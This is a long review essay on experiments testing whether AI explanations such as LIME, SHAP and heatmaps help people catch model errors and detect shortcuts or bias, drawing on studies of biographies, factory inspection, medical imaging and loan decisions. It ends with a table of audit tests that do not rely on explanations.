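In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that their explanations reduced overreliance when decisions were easy but not when they were hard. This looks like the reverse of the maze result.

In 2023, researchers at LMU Munich and the institute fortiss ran this experiment with 200 people, who read short biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five, such as surgeon, physician or professor. An AI suggested an answer, and 97 of the participants also saw LIME highlights on the words that counted for and against it. The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong. They chose ones where most people in a preliminary test had disagreed with the AI, so that if participants agreed with it, its advice was the likely reason. Each participant saw five of these with the AI's advice,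 mixed with 14 cases where the AI was right.

Participants also classified some biographies without any help, and the researchers used those answers to measure difficulty. If a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Difficulty is 0 when everyone chooses the same answer and 1 when the most popular of the five options gets 20% of the choices, the lowest share possible. The 14 biographies ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people chose the most popular answer, to 0.66, where 47% did.

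On the easiest biographies, people accepted wrong advice less often when they saw the highlights. This benefit shrank as difficulty rose and, according to the published odds ratios, disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5, where roughly 60% of unaided people would give the same answer. On harder biographies, the estimate suggests that highlights made people accept wrong advice more often, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

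The evidence for the overall pattern isn't strong either. The highlights' effect on agreement with the AI varied with difficulty to a statistically significant degree (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118). When Zhang and colleagues divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups and compared the results with people's unaided answers, they found no significant difference between advice with highlights and advice without them in any group. Wrong advice increased wrong answers at every level of difficulty, with or without highlights.

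The highlights may also have made wrong advice more tempting to people who resisted it. Ninety-one participants completed an optional survey. Among those who had rejected wrong advice, people who had seen highlights said they had considered it somewhat more seriously than people who had not (p = 0.06).

The maze and biography results are compatible because difficulty meant different things in the two experiments. In both, explanations helped when people could recognize a wrong answer with little effort. A large maze takes longer to solve than a small one, but it has one correct exit, and anyone can confirm that a path is wrong by following it into a wall. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but it is hard to classify because two professions both seem plausible. Highlighting the word "patients", for example, doesn't show whether the person is a surgeon or a physician.

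Many decisions that overseers face are more like the ambiguous biographies than the mazes. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were right only 73% of the time without AI, and obviously misplaced heatmaps hardly helped them. Participants in the 2026 car-price experiment rated their task's difficulty at 5.8 out of 7, and those who saw SHAP scores made no fewer harmful switches than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which feature attributions improved how people relied on the model in a task they knew something about, but not in one they knew less about.

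The beer reviews fit this pattern less well. Unaided people got over 80% right, so the task was easy, yet highlighted words made people accept more wrong advice. Different comparison groups may explain the conflict. In Bansal's experiment, people without highlights still saw the AI's confidence, which already helped them spot doubtful advice. In the biography experiment, people without highlights saw only the AI's answer, so highlights could help more. An experiment that varied confidence and highlights separately, on the same biographies, could test this.

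### Long experiments

Some overreliance may come from the experiments themselves. Participants often work through 20 to 50 similar cases in one sitting, and they may get tired or bored and start agreeing with everything. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), with 47 people and 50 biographies. They divided the cases into ten blocks of five, each with one wrong piece of advice. Some people did all the blocks in one session, while others did one block at a time, with at least an hour between them.

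In the single session, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last, while people spent less and less time on each case, as one would expect if they were getting tired. But short sessions didn't reduce overreliance on average. Among people in the short sessions, overreliance rose over time if they saw LIME highlights and fell slightly if they didn't, though the groups were so small that this difference may not be reliable. People also complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may have been just as tiresome as the long one. The researchers couldn't tell whether fatigue or growing trust in the AI caused the rise.

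Fatigue probably doesn't explain the clinicians' errors, since each of them saw only six cases with AI advice. Experiments in which fatigue does contribute to errors may be realistic, because a fraud analyst with a queue of payments has more cases to review than most research participants.

### Deciding first

Designers can also try to make people think before they accept advice, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgments. Software can make people record their own answer before they see the AI's, or make them wait to see it. In the terms of Vasconcelos and colleagues, this increases the effort of simply accepting the advice, whereas a good explanation reduces the effort of checking it.

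Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people accepted wrong advice significantly less often with cognitive forcing than with ordinary explanations. But people trusted and liked the cognitive forcing designs less, and those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. Cognitive forcing may therefore be least helpful to reviewers who prefer not to think hard about each case.

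It can also make people reject good advice. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants in the 2021 experiment relied less on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Since right advice is usually more common than wrong advice, this can cancel out the benefit, unless accepting wrong advice is especially harmful.

Forming an opinion first also doesn't guarantee that people will stick to it when they are right. In the car-price experiment, people answered on their own first and still made about one harmful switch each, out of about six occasions when the AI was wrong. No group saw the AI's advice straight away, so we can't tell how many harmful switches deciding first prevented. Matschak and colleagues still recommend the practice. They also suggest, but haven't tested, reminding users that the final decision is theirs and asking them to justify any change of answer.

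Having people reach their own decision before they see the model's score takes time, which may be the biggest obstacle to doing it at work. The score made the fraud analysts in the follow-up study much faster, and the retailer would probably lose most of the time saved if they had to decide first. The retailer could require this step only for large payments, where a missed fraud costs the most.

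## Where have attributions helped people catch a model's errors?

The clearest success comes from a Siemens factory, where workers who saw heatmaps corrected more of an AI's mistakes than workers who saw only its score. The defects were probably easy to see once workers knew where to look. Other experiments also found gains in accuracy, but these came mostly from people accepting more of the AI's correct advice, or from tests in which the AI made no mistakes.

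### Circuit boards

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) compared AI advice with and without heatmaps in two experiments, one with factory workers and one with radiologists. The factory experiment took place in summer 2021 at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. Each of 48 workers had 35 minutes to check 200 photographs of circuit boards, or about ten seconds per photograph. Twenty-eight of the photographs showed a defect, such as a missing or wrong component.

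Every worker saw a quality score from 0 to 100 and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that marked where the board seemed to differ from one without defects.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards that a worker rejects and the share of faultless boards that the worker approves. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, because a worker who approved every board would find no defects but still have an accuracy of 86%, compared with a balanced accuracy of 50%.

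| | Factory, score only | Factory, score and heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Typical seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

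The factory workers who saw heatmaps accepted more of the AI's correct advice and overruled more of its wrong advice than those who didn't, and both differences were statistically significant. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers without heatmaps scored lower than that on average, while 73% of the workers with heatmaps scored higher.

Most of the extra correct decisions with heatmaps still came from workers accepting the AI's correct advice. The AI's published accuracy implies that it made only five errors on the 200 photographs: two missed defects and three false alarms. The average worker caught 4.8 of these errors with heatmaps and 4.3 without. The heatmaps also led the average worker to overrule correct advice about ten fewer times across the 200 photographs.

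The evidence on error-catching comes from only five photographs, the same five for every worker, so heatmaps might have helped more or less with a different set. Defects were also more common than in normal production, which may have made both groups more alert. In the study's favor, Senoner and colleagues registered their hypotheses and their rules for excluding participants in advance. At least one of them now works at EthonAI, a Zurich company that develops AI for factories, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

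Unlike LIME and SHAP scores, these heatmaps marked where a board looked abnormal, which comes close to pointing at the defect. If the AI raised a false alarm, a worker could look at the marked spot, see that the component was in place and approve the board. It is less clear how a heatmap would help with a defect the AI missed. Perhaps it sometimes marked the right spot even though the score stayed above 90.

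### Chest X-rays

In early 2024, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. They saw the same kind of AI score, with or without a heatmap. This AI was less accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 82.2%. It again got five images wrong, missing lesions in two patients and raising three false alarms.

The heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy by 4.7 points, but the radiologists caught slightly fewer of the AI's five errors, about 2.5 with heatmaps and 2.9 without them. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for this drop, and it may be due to chance. But there is no sign that the heatmaps helped radiologists notice when the AI was wrong.

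The whole gain came from healthy patients. Radiologists in both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, but the published rates imply that they correctly cleared about 33 of the 43 healthy X-rays with heatmaps and 29 without. Missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, so the radiologists probably leaned towards caution. The heatmaps seem to have made them more willing to believe the AI when it rated an X-ray as clear. This would spare some patients a needless scan, but it reduces underreliance on the AI rather than helping radiologists catch its errors.

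The difference between the two tasks may explain the different results. A worker who looks at the right spot on the board can see whether a component is missing, but a radiologist who looks at a faint shadow on an X-ray still has to decide whether it is a lesion. A heatmap over a harmless shadow might even make it look more suspicious.

### Skin lesions, brain scans and arrows on X-rays

Melanoma is a skin cancer that can look much like a harmless mole. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model that names the features behind its diagnosis, such as thick branching lines, and outlines them on the image. An ordinary heatmap shows a doctor which areas of the image influenced the diagnosis, but not which features the model detected there.

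In one test, 116 clinicians diagnosed images with the model's advice alone and later diagnosed the same images with explanations added. The advice alone raised their balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations brought it to 73.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians also accepted 67.9% of the wrong advice with explanations, compared with 63.0% without. That increase wasn't statistically significant either, but if real, it would mean that explanations led clinicians to miss more of the model's errors. With explanations, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the model's decisions by 18%.

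Explanations did improve accuracy with a later version of the model. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the model's advice alone to 82.7% with explanations added. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well.

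Any of three changes might explain the better result. The new model was more accurate, and it displayed only its highest-confidence explanation, while the earlier model displayed all of them. The dermatologists also had less to do than the clinicians in the 2024 study, who had to rate their confidence and trust as well as diagnose the lesion.

The gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist, and practice may have contributed to it. Everyone saw the images with plain advice first, and the same images with explanations at least two weeks later. But the dermatologists didn't know the images were repeated, and Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors remember medical images poorly. The 2024 study used the same order and found no significant gain, so practice alone doesn't guarantee one.

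The accuracy figures from 2025 also combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. Among the cases in an eye-tracking analysis, dermatologists disagreed with the model 95 times out of 753 when they saw explanations and 109 times when they didn't. Some of the gain may therefore have come from dermatologists accepting correct advice, as it did for the radiologists.

Explanations added even less in an experiment with neurosurgeons. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. When the heatmaps led neurosurgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong. The heatmaps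 evidently prompted some corrections, but also enough new mistakes to cancel much of the benefit.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a result that looks more encouraging. The researchers showed 223 physicians chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, and for some cases they added arrows pointing to the relevant area. The arrows raised the accuracy of emergency and internal-medicine physicians by 5.7 points. Radiologists' gain of 3.4 points was not statistically significant.

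But the suggested diagnosis was correct in every case, and a senior radiologist had drawn the arrows. The physicians could only go wrong by rejecting the advice, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the advice. Gaube and colleagues chose this design to test an ideal situation. In an earlier study with the same X-rays, they had found that physicians often failed to reject wrong advice, and they expected these participants would have failed too if the advice had been wrong.

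### Reviews of heatmap experiments

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 experiments on heatmaps for images, 47 of which compared people with heatmaps to people without them. In at least one respect, heatmaps helped in 26 of the 47, made no difference in 33, and did harm in 14. The counts overlap because a single experiment can have all three results, for example with different kinds of images. They don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 experiments reported any statistical test.

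Whether heatmaps helped depended heavily on what the experimenters asked. Some asked what the AI would predict, whether it was right, or whether it had a bias. Others asked about the image, such as whether it showed a tumor. Heatmaps helped more often with questions about the AI, and mainly when the AI was wrong. With questions about the image, they helped only when the AI was right. Radiologists and factory inspectors have to answer questions about the image, so on this evidence heatmaps tend not to help them when the AI is wrong, which is when they most need help.

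Müller concedes that the boundary between the two kinds of question is fluid. Müller counts accepting or rejecting an AI's prediction as a question about the AI, although it is nearly the same task as classifying the image. Heatmaps also failed to explain some kinds of error. When a model kept confusing two similar species of fox, heatmaps didn't help people predict which one it would choose, presumably because the heatmaps looked almost identical whether the model was right or wrong.

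The journal version of the review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), adds that the AI's accuracy strongly influenced the results, while the heatmaps had surprisingly little influence. Even badly distorted heatmaps usually didn't make people perform worse. The fraud experiments found something similar with placebo explanations.

The 2026 review by Ud Din and colleagues covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that directly measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported an improvement. But the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 studies at low risk of bias, and the more rigorous studies of heatmaps were less favorable. One of the eight low-risk studies, with 28 clinicians, found that adding maps of a breast tumor's location lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the simplest display.

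Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two found an improvement, one by presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis and the other by showing similar past cases. Neither relied on ordinary heatmaps. In a larger experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heatmaps didn't reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical details. The reviewers left this experiment out of their main analysis because researchers had made the explanations by hand.

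Evidence from live clinical work is even scarcer. In one hospital study, 45 emergency physicians received an AI's predictions and heatmaps while interpreting chest X-rays for COVID-19, and they did not change their diagnoses. The AI was accurate, so its output may have added nothing they didn't already know. A study across three medical centers found a significant improvement in diagnosis. As the review describes them, neither study separates the effect of the heatmaps from that of the predictions.

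### What separates gains from null results?

The best explanation for the factory result is that people could check the defect at a glance. This also fits what Müller had argued before the factory study appeared, that heatmaps should help when the hard part of a task is knowing where to look. Müller's review couldn't test this properly because it excluded experiments on finding targets, which had compared people who had both an AI and heatmaps with people who had neither.

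The idea also explains some failures. In a 2020 experiment, heatmaps didn't help people estimate the age of faces. The participants presumably knew where to look, but not how to turn wrinkles into a number of years. Tumors and lung lesions do have a location, but finding it is only part of the diagnosis.

Even when a defect is visible, a heatmap has to mark the right place to help people catch the model's error, and some highlights in the chocolate-factory experiments from a paper Müller co-authored marked the wrong one. The marked area also has to make the error apparent to the person looking at it, which the areas of bone marked for the clinicians in Jabbour's study apparently didn't do.

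This explanation is based on comparisons between experiments that differ in many other ways. A better test would give the same workers both obvious and ambiguous defects, with and without heatmaps, and include enough AI errors to measure how many the workers catch.

Expertise is a much weaker predictor of whether attributions help. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as the 7.7-point gain among factory workers. The defects were apparently visible to anyone. In the X-ray study that used arrows, the less specialized physicians gained more than the radiologists, though the radiologists had less room to improve.

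The melanoma studies had conflicting results on whether experience affects how much explanations help. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience examining skin lesions gained slightly more from explanations, and those who rarely examined them became less accurate. The 2025 study found no relationship with years of experience. Expertise may also affect which display works best. In a 2024 study of bone fractures, more experienced radiologists benefited from finely detailed heatmaps, while less experienced ones did better with conventional coloring.

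Heatmaps might be more useful under time pressure, since they save people from searching the whole image. The factory workers had about ten seconds per photograph, and six of the 56 who started didn't finish in time. The radiologists had 42 seconds per X-ray and used about ten. But the 2025 melanoma study found a gain without a strict time limit, so heatmaps can help without time pressure. None of these experiments varied the time limit while keeping the task the same. The heatmaps also didn't make the factory workers or radiologists significantly faster, and in some of the experiments Müller reviewed, they slowed people down.

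The model's accuracy also matters, because people become more accurate just by agreeing more often with a model that is better than they are. The factory AI was right on 97.5% of the photographs, and workers without heatmaps lost accuracy mostly by overruling it when it was right. The 2025 melanoma model was also better than the 2024 one. Agreeing more often with an accurate model can explain gains in overall accuracy, but not why the factory workers with heatmaps also overruled the AI more often when it was wrong.

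Senoner and colleagues suggest that heatmaps helped less in Jabbour's experiment because the clinicians also saw heatmaps from biased models, which may have reduced their trust in the AI. If so, part of the benefit of heatmaps depends on people trusting a trustworthy model. Overseers can't count on that benefit, because part of their job is to find out whether the model is trustworthy.

### Bar charts and tabular data

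Neither review covers tabular data, such as payment records or loan applications, so we can't tell from them how often bar charts of attributions help people catch errors. The fraud, loan and car-price experiments from the earlier sections include no clear case of this. The closest known case is Wang and Yin's 2021 experiment, where feature attributions improved reliance in the more familiar task, though a thorough search might find others.

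*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 121 clinicians judged from a patient's symptoms and a photograph of the throat whether the patient had strep throat. They were more accurate with an AI's advice than with a standard scoring rule. Some saw a bar chart of how much each of four signs, such as redness and pus, contributed to the AI's prediction.

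The experiment can't show that the bar chart helped anyone catch an error, because the researchers wrote the AI's predictions and made all of them correct. Everyone who received the AI's advice also received some kind of supporting information, so there was no comparison group that received the advice alone. Each clinician judged only four cases with the AI.

A bar chart might work like the factory heatmap if people could see the mistake in the feature the chart highlights. For example, a fraud model might give a payment a high score mainly because of the shipping address. If an analyst opens the record and finds that a clerk mistyped the address, they can correct it in seconds. If the address is accurate but unusual, the analyst has to investigate the customer, much as the radiologist has to interpret the shadow. Researchers could test this by planting both kinds of error in the same set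 of payments.

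## Do attributions reveal bias and shortcuts in the model itself?

Attributions can help auditors confirm a fault they already suspect, as long as it can show up as a named feature in a chart or a highlighted area in a heatmap. They are much less reliable for finding faults nobody has thought of. They also tend to miss discrimination that works through features correlated with gender or race, though auditors can often measure such discrimination directly by comparing the model's results across groups.

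### Huskies and wolves

The best-known evidence in favor of attributions comes from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

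They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The two errors were on a photograph of a husky in snow and one of a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

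| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. The two errors already pointed to it, and 12 students had listed it among their guesses before they saw any explanation. The experiment also tested only one fault, which was easy to see once highlighted. Since the students never judged a reliable classifier, we can't tell whether LIME would have made them distrust one too.

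Another experiment in the same paper used a classifier with a fault that nobody had planted. The classifier labeled online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, and got 94.0% of the test posts right. But it relied partly on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. A second version, trained without many of these words, scored lower on the test posts (88.6%) but higher on web pages from other sources (69.0%, against 57.3% for the original).

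People recruited online, who were not machine-learning experts, compared explanations of the two classifiers side by side. Most picked the one that worked better on the new web pages, although the other had higher test accuracy. In another experiment, people marked words in the explanations that the classifier shouldn't use. After three rounds of removing those words and retraining, about 11 minutes of work in all, the classifiers did much better on the new pages.

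This is arguably stronger evidence than the wolves, because the fault was real and many researchers had published classifiers with it. This kind of fault was also easy to recognize, since anyone who sees "Posting" near the top of a list knows that it has nothing to do with religion. But everyone in the comparison saw explanations of some kind, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done with the posts and predictions alone. Testing on the new web pages also exposed the fault without any explanations.

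### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

Julius Adebayo, who had led the 2018 randomization tests of heatmaps, later tested whether attributions expose faults planted in a model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on birds pasted against the sky and dogs pasted against a bamboo forest. Given backgrounds with no animal, it still chose the matching label 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds. The heatmaps emphasized the background, which revealed the fault.

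Heatmaps were less useful for detecting another fault, mislabeled training images. The researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and compared the heatmaps for those images with heatmaps from a model that had learned the correct labels. The two sets looked very similar, with scores between 0.73 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw dog photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the model. With two of the three heatmap methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third, integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps of the faulty model highlighted the wrong part of the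 picture, yet some still recommended it. They rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because those models gave visibly wrong answers. An auditor can't rely on wrong answers to reveal a shortcut, because a model that uses one can give right answers until it is used on new data.

In these tests, the researchers knew which images to look at. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who doesn't. She receives a model that detects knee arthritis, and she doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays. To find out from heatmaps, she has to look at a tagged X-ray and ask for the explanation of the diagnosis that the tag goes with. If one X-ray in 50 has a tag and she looks at ten at random, there is an 82% chance that she sees no tag. Someone who already suspects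 the tag can go straight to the tagged X-rays.

To test both situations, the researchers trained models to rely on a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The heatmaps marked the tag and the stripes in images that contained them. But they also tended to mark the tag when the model didn't rely on it, so a heatmap could lead an auditor to reject a sound model. With the blurred background, the heatmaps were unreliable even on images that contained the blur. They would presumably also be unreliable for a 2019 hip-fracture model that relied on scanner type, since a scanner's influence needn't be in any one part of the picture.

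The researchers concluded that heatmaps gave no clear warning on images without the tag, but their numbers are slightly more favorable to heatmaps. For three of the four heatmap methods, the similarity between the faulty model's heatmaps and a sound model's was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the fault did change the heatmaps. However, an auditor rarely has a sound copy of the model for comparison, and the difference wouldn't identify the tag as the cause.

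In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated on the same five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on one:

| What people saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Predictions and heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
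| Predictions and concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Heatmaps moved people from recommending the faulty model to the middle of the scale, and the warning didn't move them any further. Only people who had both the warning and concept scores rejected the model. These scores come from TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. The user therefore has to think of the shortcut before TCAV can test for it.

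*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes a more hopeful argument, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to score any type of explanation on this ability. A good score would show that the explanation contains a trace of the shortcut, but not that people notice the trace and act on it, which many people in Adebayo's experiments failed to do.

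### Data scientists' mistakes

Professional developers misread attributions too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model, which adds up one function per feature so software can plot each function directly.

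The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. This made the predictions jump at 38, and only four of the 11 data scientists questioned the jump. Only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. On average, the data scientists identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as identifying one. They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

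Some people used the charts to explain away what they saw. One SHAP user compared average ages in the data and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" This agreement proved little, because the model had learned from the same data.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features seemed the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. At most 6% could accurately say what the scores on any type of chart meant, and about half didn't understand them at all.

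Others used the charts well. One participant with only two months' experience saw the jump in the late thirties and worried that the model had learned something about one group of people. Participants with such suspicions usually wanted more tests before deployment. Participants who read the charts more accurately were also less willing to deploy the model.

Everyone in the study worked with an explanation tool, so it can't show whether the tools made people better or worse at finding problems. It also tested data scientists rather than outside auditors, and the software may have improved since 2020. But people who read the charts correctly can still be misled. For example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed in 2025 that a feature can have an average SHAP score of zero and still affect the model's output.

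### Discrimination through other features

A lender can leave gender out of its model and still treat women worse. Suppose the model scores applicants as

5 − 2 × career break

where "career break" is 1 for people who have taken one and 0 for everyone else. Half the applicants are women. If 60% of the women and 10% of the men have taken a break, women score 3.8 on average and men score 4.8.

Gender isn't an input, so it can't appear in the attributions. A woman who has taken a career break sees "career break: −1.3", because 35% of all applicants have taken one and −2 × (1 − 0.35) = −1.3. A man who has taken a break sees the same chart. The chart doesn't show that women are six times as likely as men to have taken a break. "Career break" is a *proxy* for gender, meaning a feature that carries information about a protected attribute such as gender or race. A reader may guess the connection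 here, but a real model can spread the same effect over a dozen features, each with an attribution too small to be among the top four on an analyst's screen.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice proxies. Participants saw a model's predictions and judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers had biased the model against women. In one version, the applications listed gender and the model used it. In the other, the applications listed the applicant's university instead, and the model penalized women's colleges. In each round of ten applications, the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men.

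Charts of how much each feature contributed helped people recognize the bias when gender was on the chart, but not when university served as a proxy for gender. In both cases, the charts also led people to accept more of the model's biased predictions. Even people whose charts showed gender made less fair decisions overall than people without charts.

After the first round, the researchers told participants that the model favored men. They also told some of those who had seen universities how strongly each university was associated with women. In the university version, participants became more aware of the unfairness if they learned both facts, or if they learned only about the bias but also had the charts. These participants then predicted on-time repayment for more women. Practice may have contributed, because the disclosures came between two rounds of the same task. Still, telling people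 about the bias and its connection to the university worked better than showing them a chart alone.

### Overrides that don't correct errors

Seeing a protected attribute in an explanation can also prompt people to overrule a model without making their decisions more accurate. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to decide whether 14 short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. The AI advising them made six errors, all in line with gender stereotypes. It labeled three women who were professors as teachers and three men who were teachers as professors.

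One group saw only the advice. A second group also saw LIME highlights from a model that used job-relevant words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third saw the advice with highlights from a model that used gendered words, such as "husband", "wife" and pronouns. The two models gave the same advice on all 14 biographies, so the second and third groups differed only in the highlights they saw.

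People rated the model that used gendered words less fair, at 2.5 out of 5 compared with 3.5, and overruled it more often. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by the researchers' business school, Texas McCombs, reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points in how often they did so. But people overruled both right and wrong advice more often. Accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related ones and 58.0% with gendered ones, and these differences could be due to chance.

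The gendered highlights made people's errors more equal between women and men. Without highlights, people mistook 41% of women professors for teachers but only 22% of men professors, a gap of 19.3 points. With gendered highlights, the gap fell to 9.7 points because people made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. Job-related highlights widened the gap because people followed stereotyped advice when the reasons looked sensible.

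The gap in error rates between two groups can shrink without the total number of mistakes falling. If a reviewer misjudges 40 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men, and later misjudges 35 women and 25 men, the gap halves but the total is still 60. The reviewer is no better at spotting wrong advice, which is what an overseer needs to do, though some people would call the change progress because the mistakes are spread more equally between men and women.

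Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that whether a model uses gender doesn't by itself determine whether its results are fair. In their experiment, both models made the same mistakes about the same people, but someone who judged the models by their highlights would have approved one and objected to the other.

The two fairness experiments seem to conflict on the effect of showing gender. In the loan experiment, charts that included gender led people to accept more of the biased predictions, whereas gendered highlights in the biographies led people to overrule more of them. This may be because gender was one bar among many on the loan charts, next to ordinary reasons such as loan size. In the biographies, the model used only words associated with gender, which made its reasons look much worse. Real models usually mix both kinds of feature, so their charts probably look more like the loan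 charts.

### Testing without explanations

An auditor can look for many of these faults without any attributions:

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scores or error rates by group | A difference between groups, including one caused by proxies | The cause of the difference |
| Change one input and rerun the model | Whether that input affects the output | Effects that come through other inputs |
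| Add a suspected shortcut to new cases | How often the shortcut changes the answer | Shortcuts nobody suspects |
| Try the model on data from another source | That the model fails on new data | The reason it fails |

Comparing groups is the most direct test for discrimination. In the career-break example, it immediately reveals the one-point gap in scores. But the auditor needs to know each applicant's group, which a lender may not record. Calculating error rates also requires knowing the right answers, which a lender lacks for the applicants it rejected.

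Gaps in error rates are also hard to measure in small groups. If a model misjudges 20% of 50 women and 10% of 50 men, the margin of error on the ten-point gap is about 14 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin is about three points. The auditor should report each group's error rate as well as the gap, because the gap can shrink when the model gets worse for one group.

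Changing one input shows whether the model uses gender directly, but it fails with proxies for much the same reason that attributions do. If gender isn't an input, the auditor can't change it. If it is, changing "woman" to "man" doesn't remove the effect of a women's college named in the application, so the auditor has to think of changing the college too.

To test whether an image model relies on a shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) propose a "spurious score". The auditor adds the suspected shortcut to images that lack it and that the model doesn't already assign to the class linked to the shortcut. The score is the share of images that switch to that class. For example, if the auditor pastes snow into 100 photographs of huskies that the model had recognized, and the model then calls 90 of them wolves, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as relying on a shortcut if its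 score was above 0.85, and as free of it if the score was below 0.1.

The score is much clearer evidence than a heatmap, but someone has to suspect snow before testing for it, and attributions can still help with that. The people who removed "Posting" and similar words from the religion classifier found them by reading the explanations and using common sense, without a list of suspects to start from. An auditor can likewise collect ideas from attributions and test each one by changing the input. A false alarm then wastes a little time but doesn't lead the auditor to reject a sound model. If the auditor finds nothing suspicious in the charts, they shouldn't take that as a sign that the model is sound.

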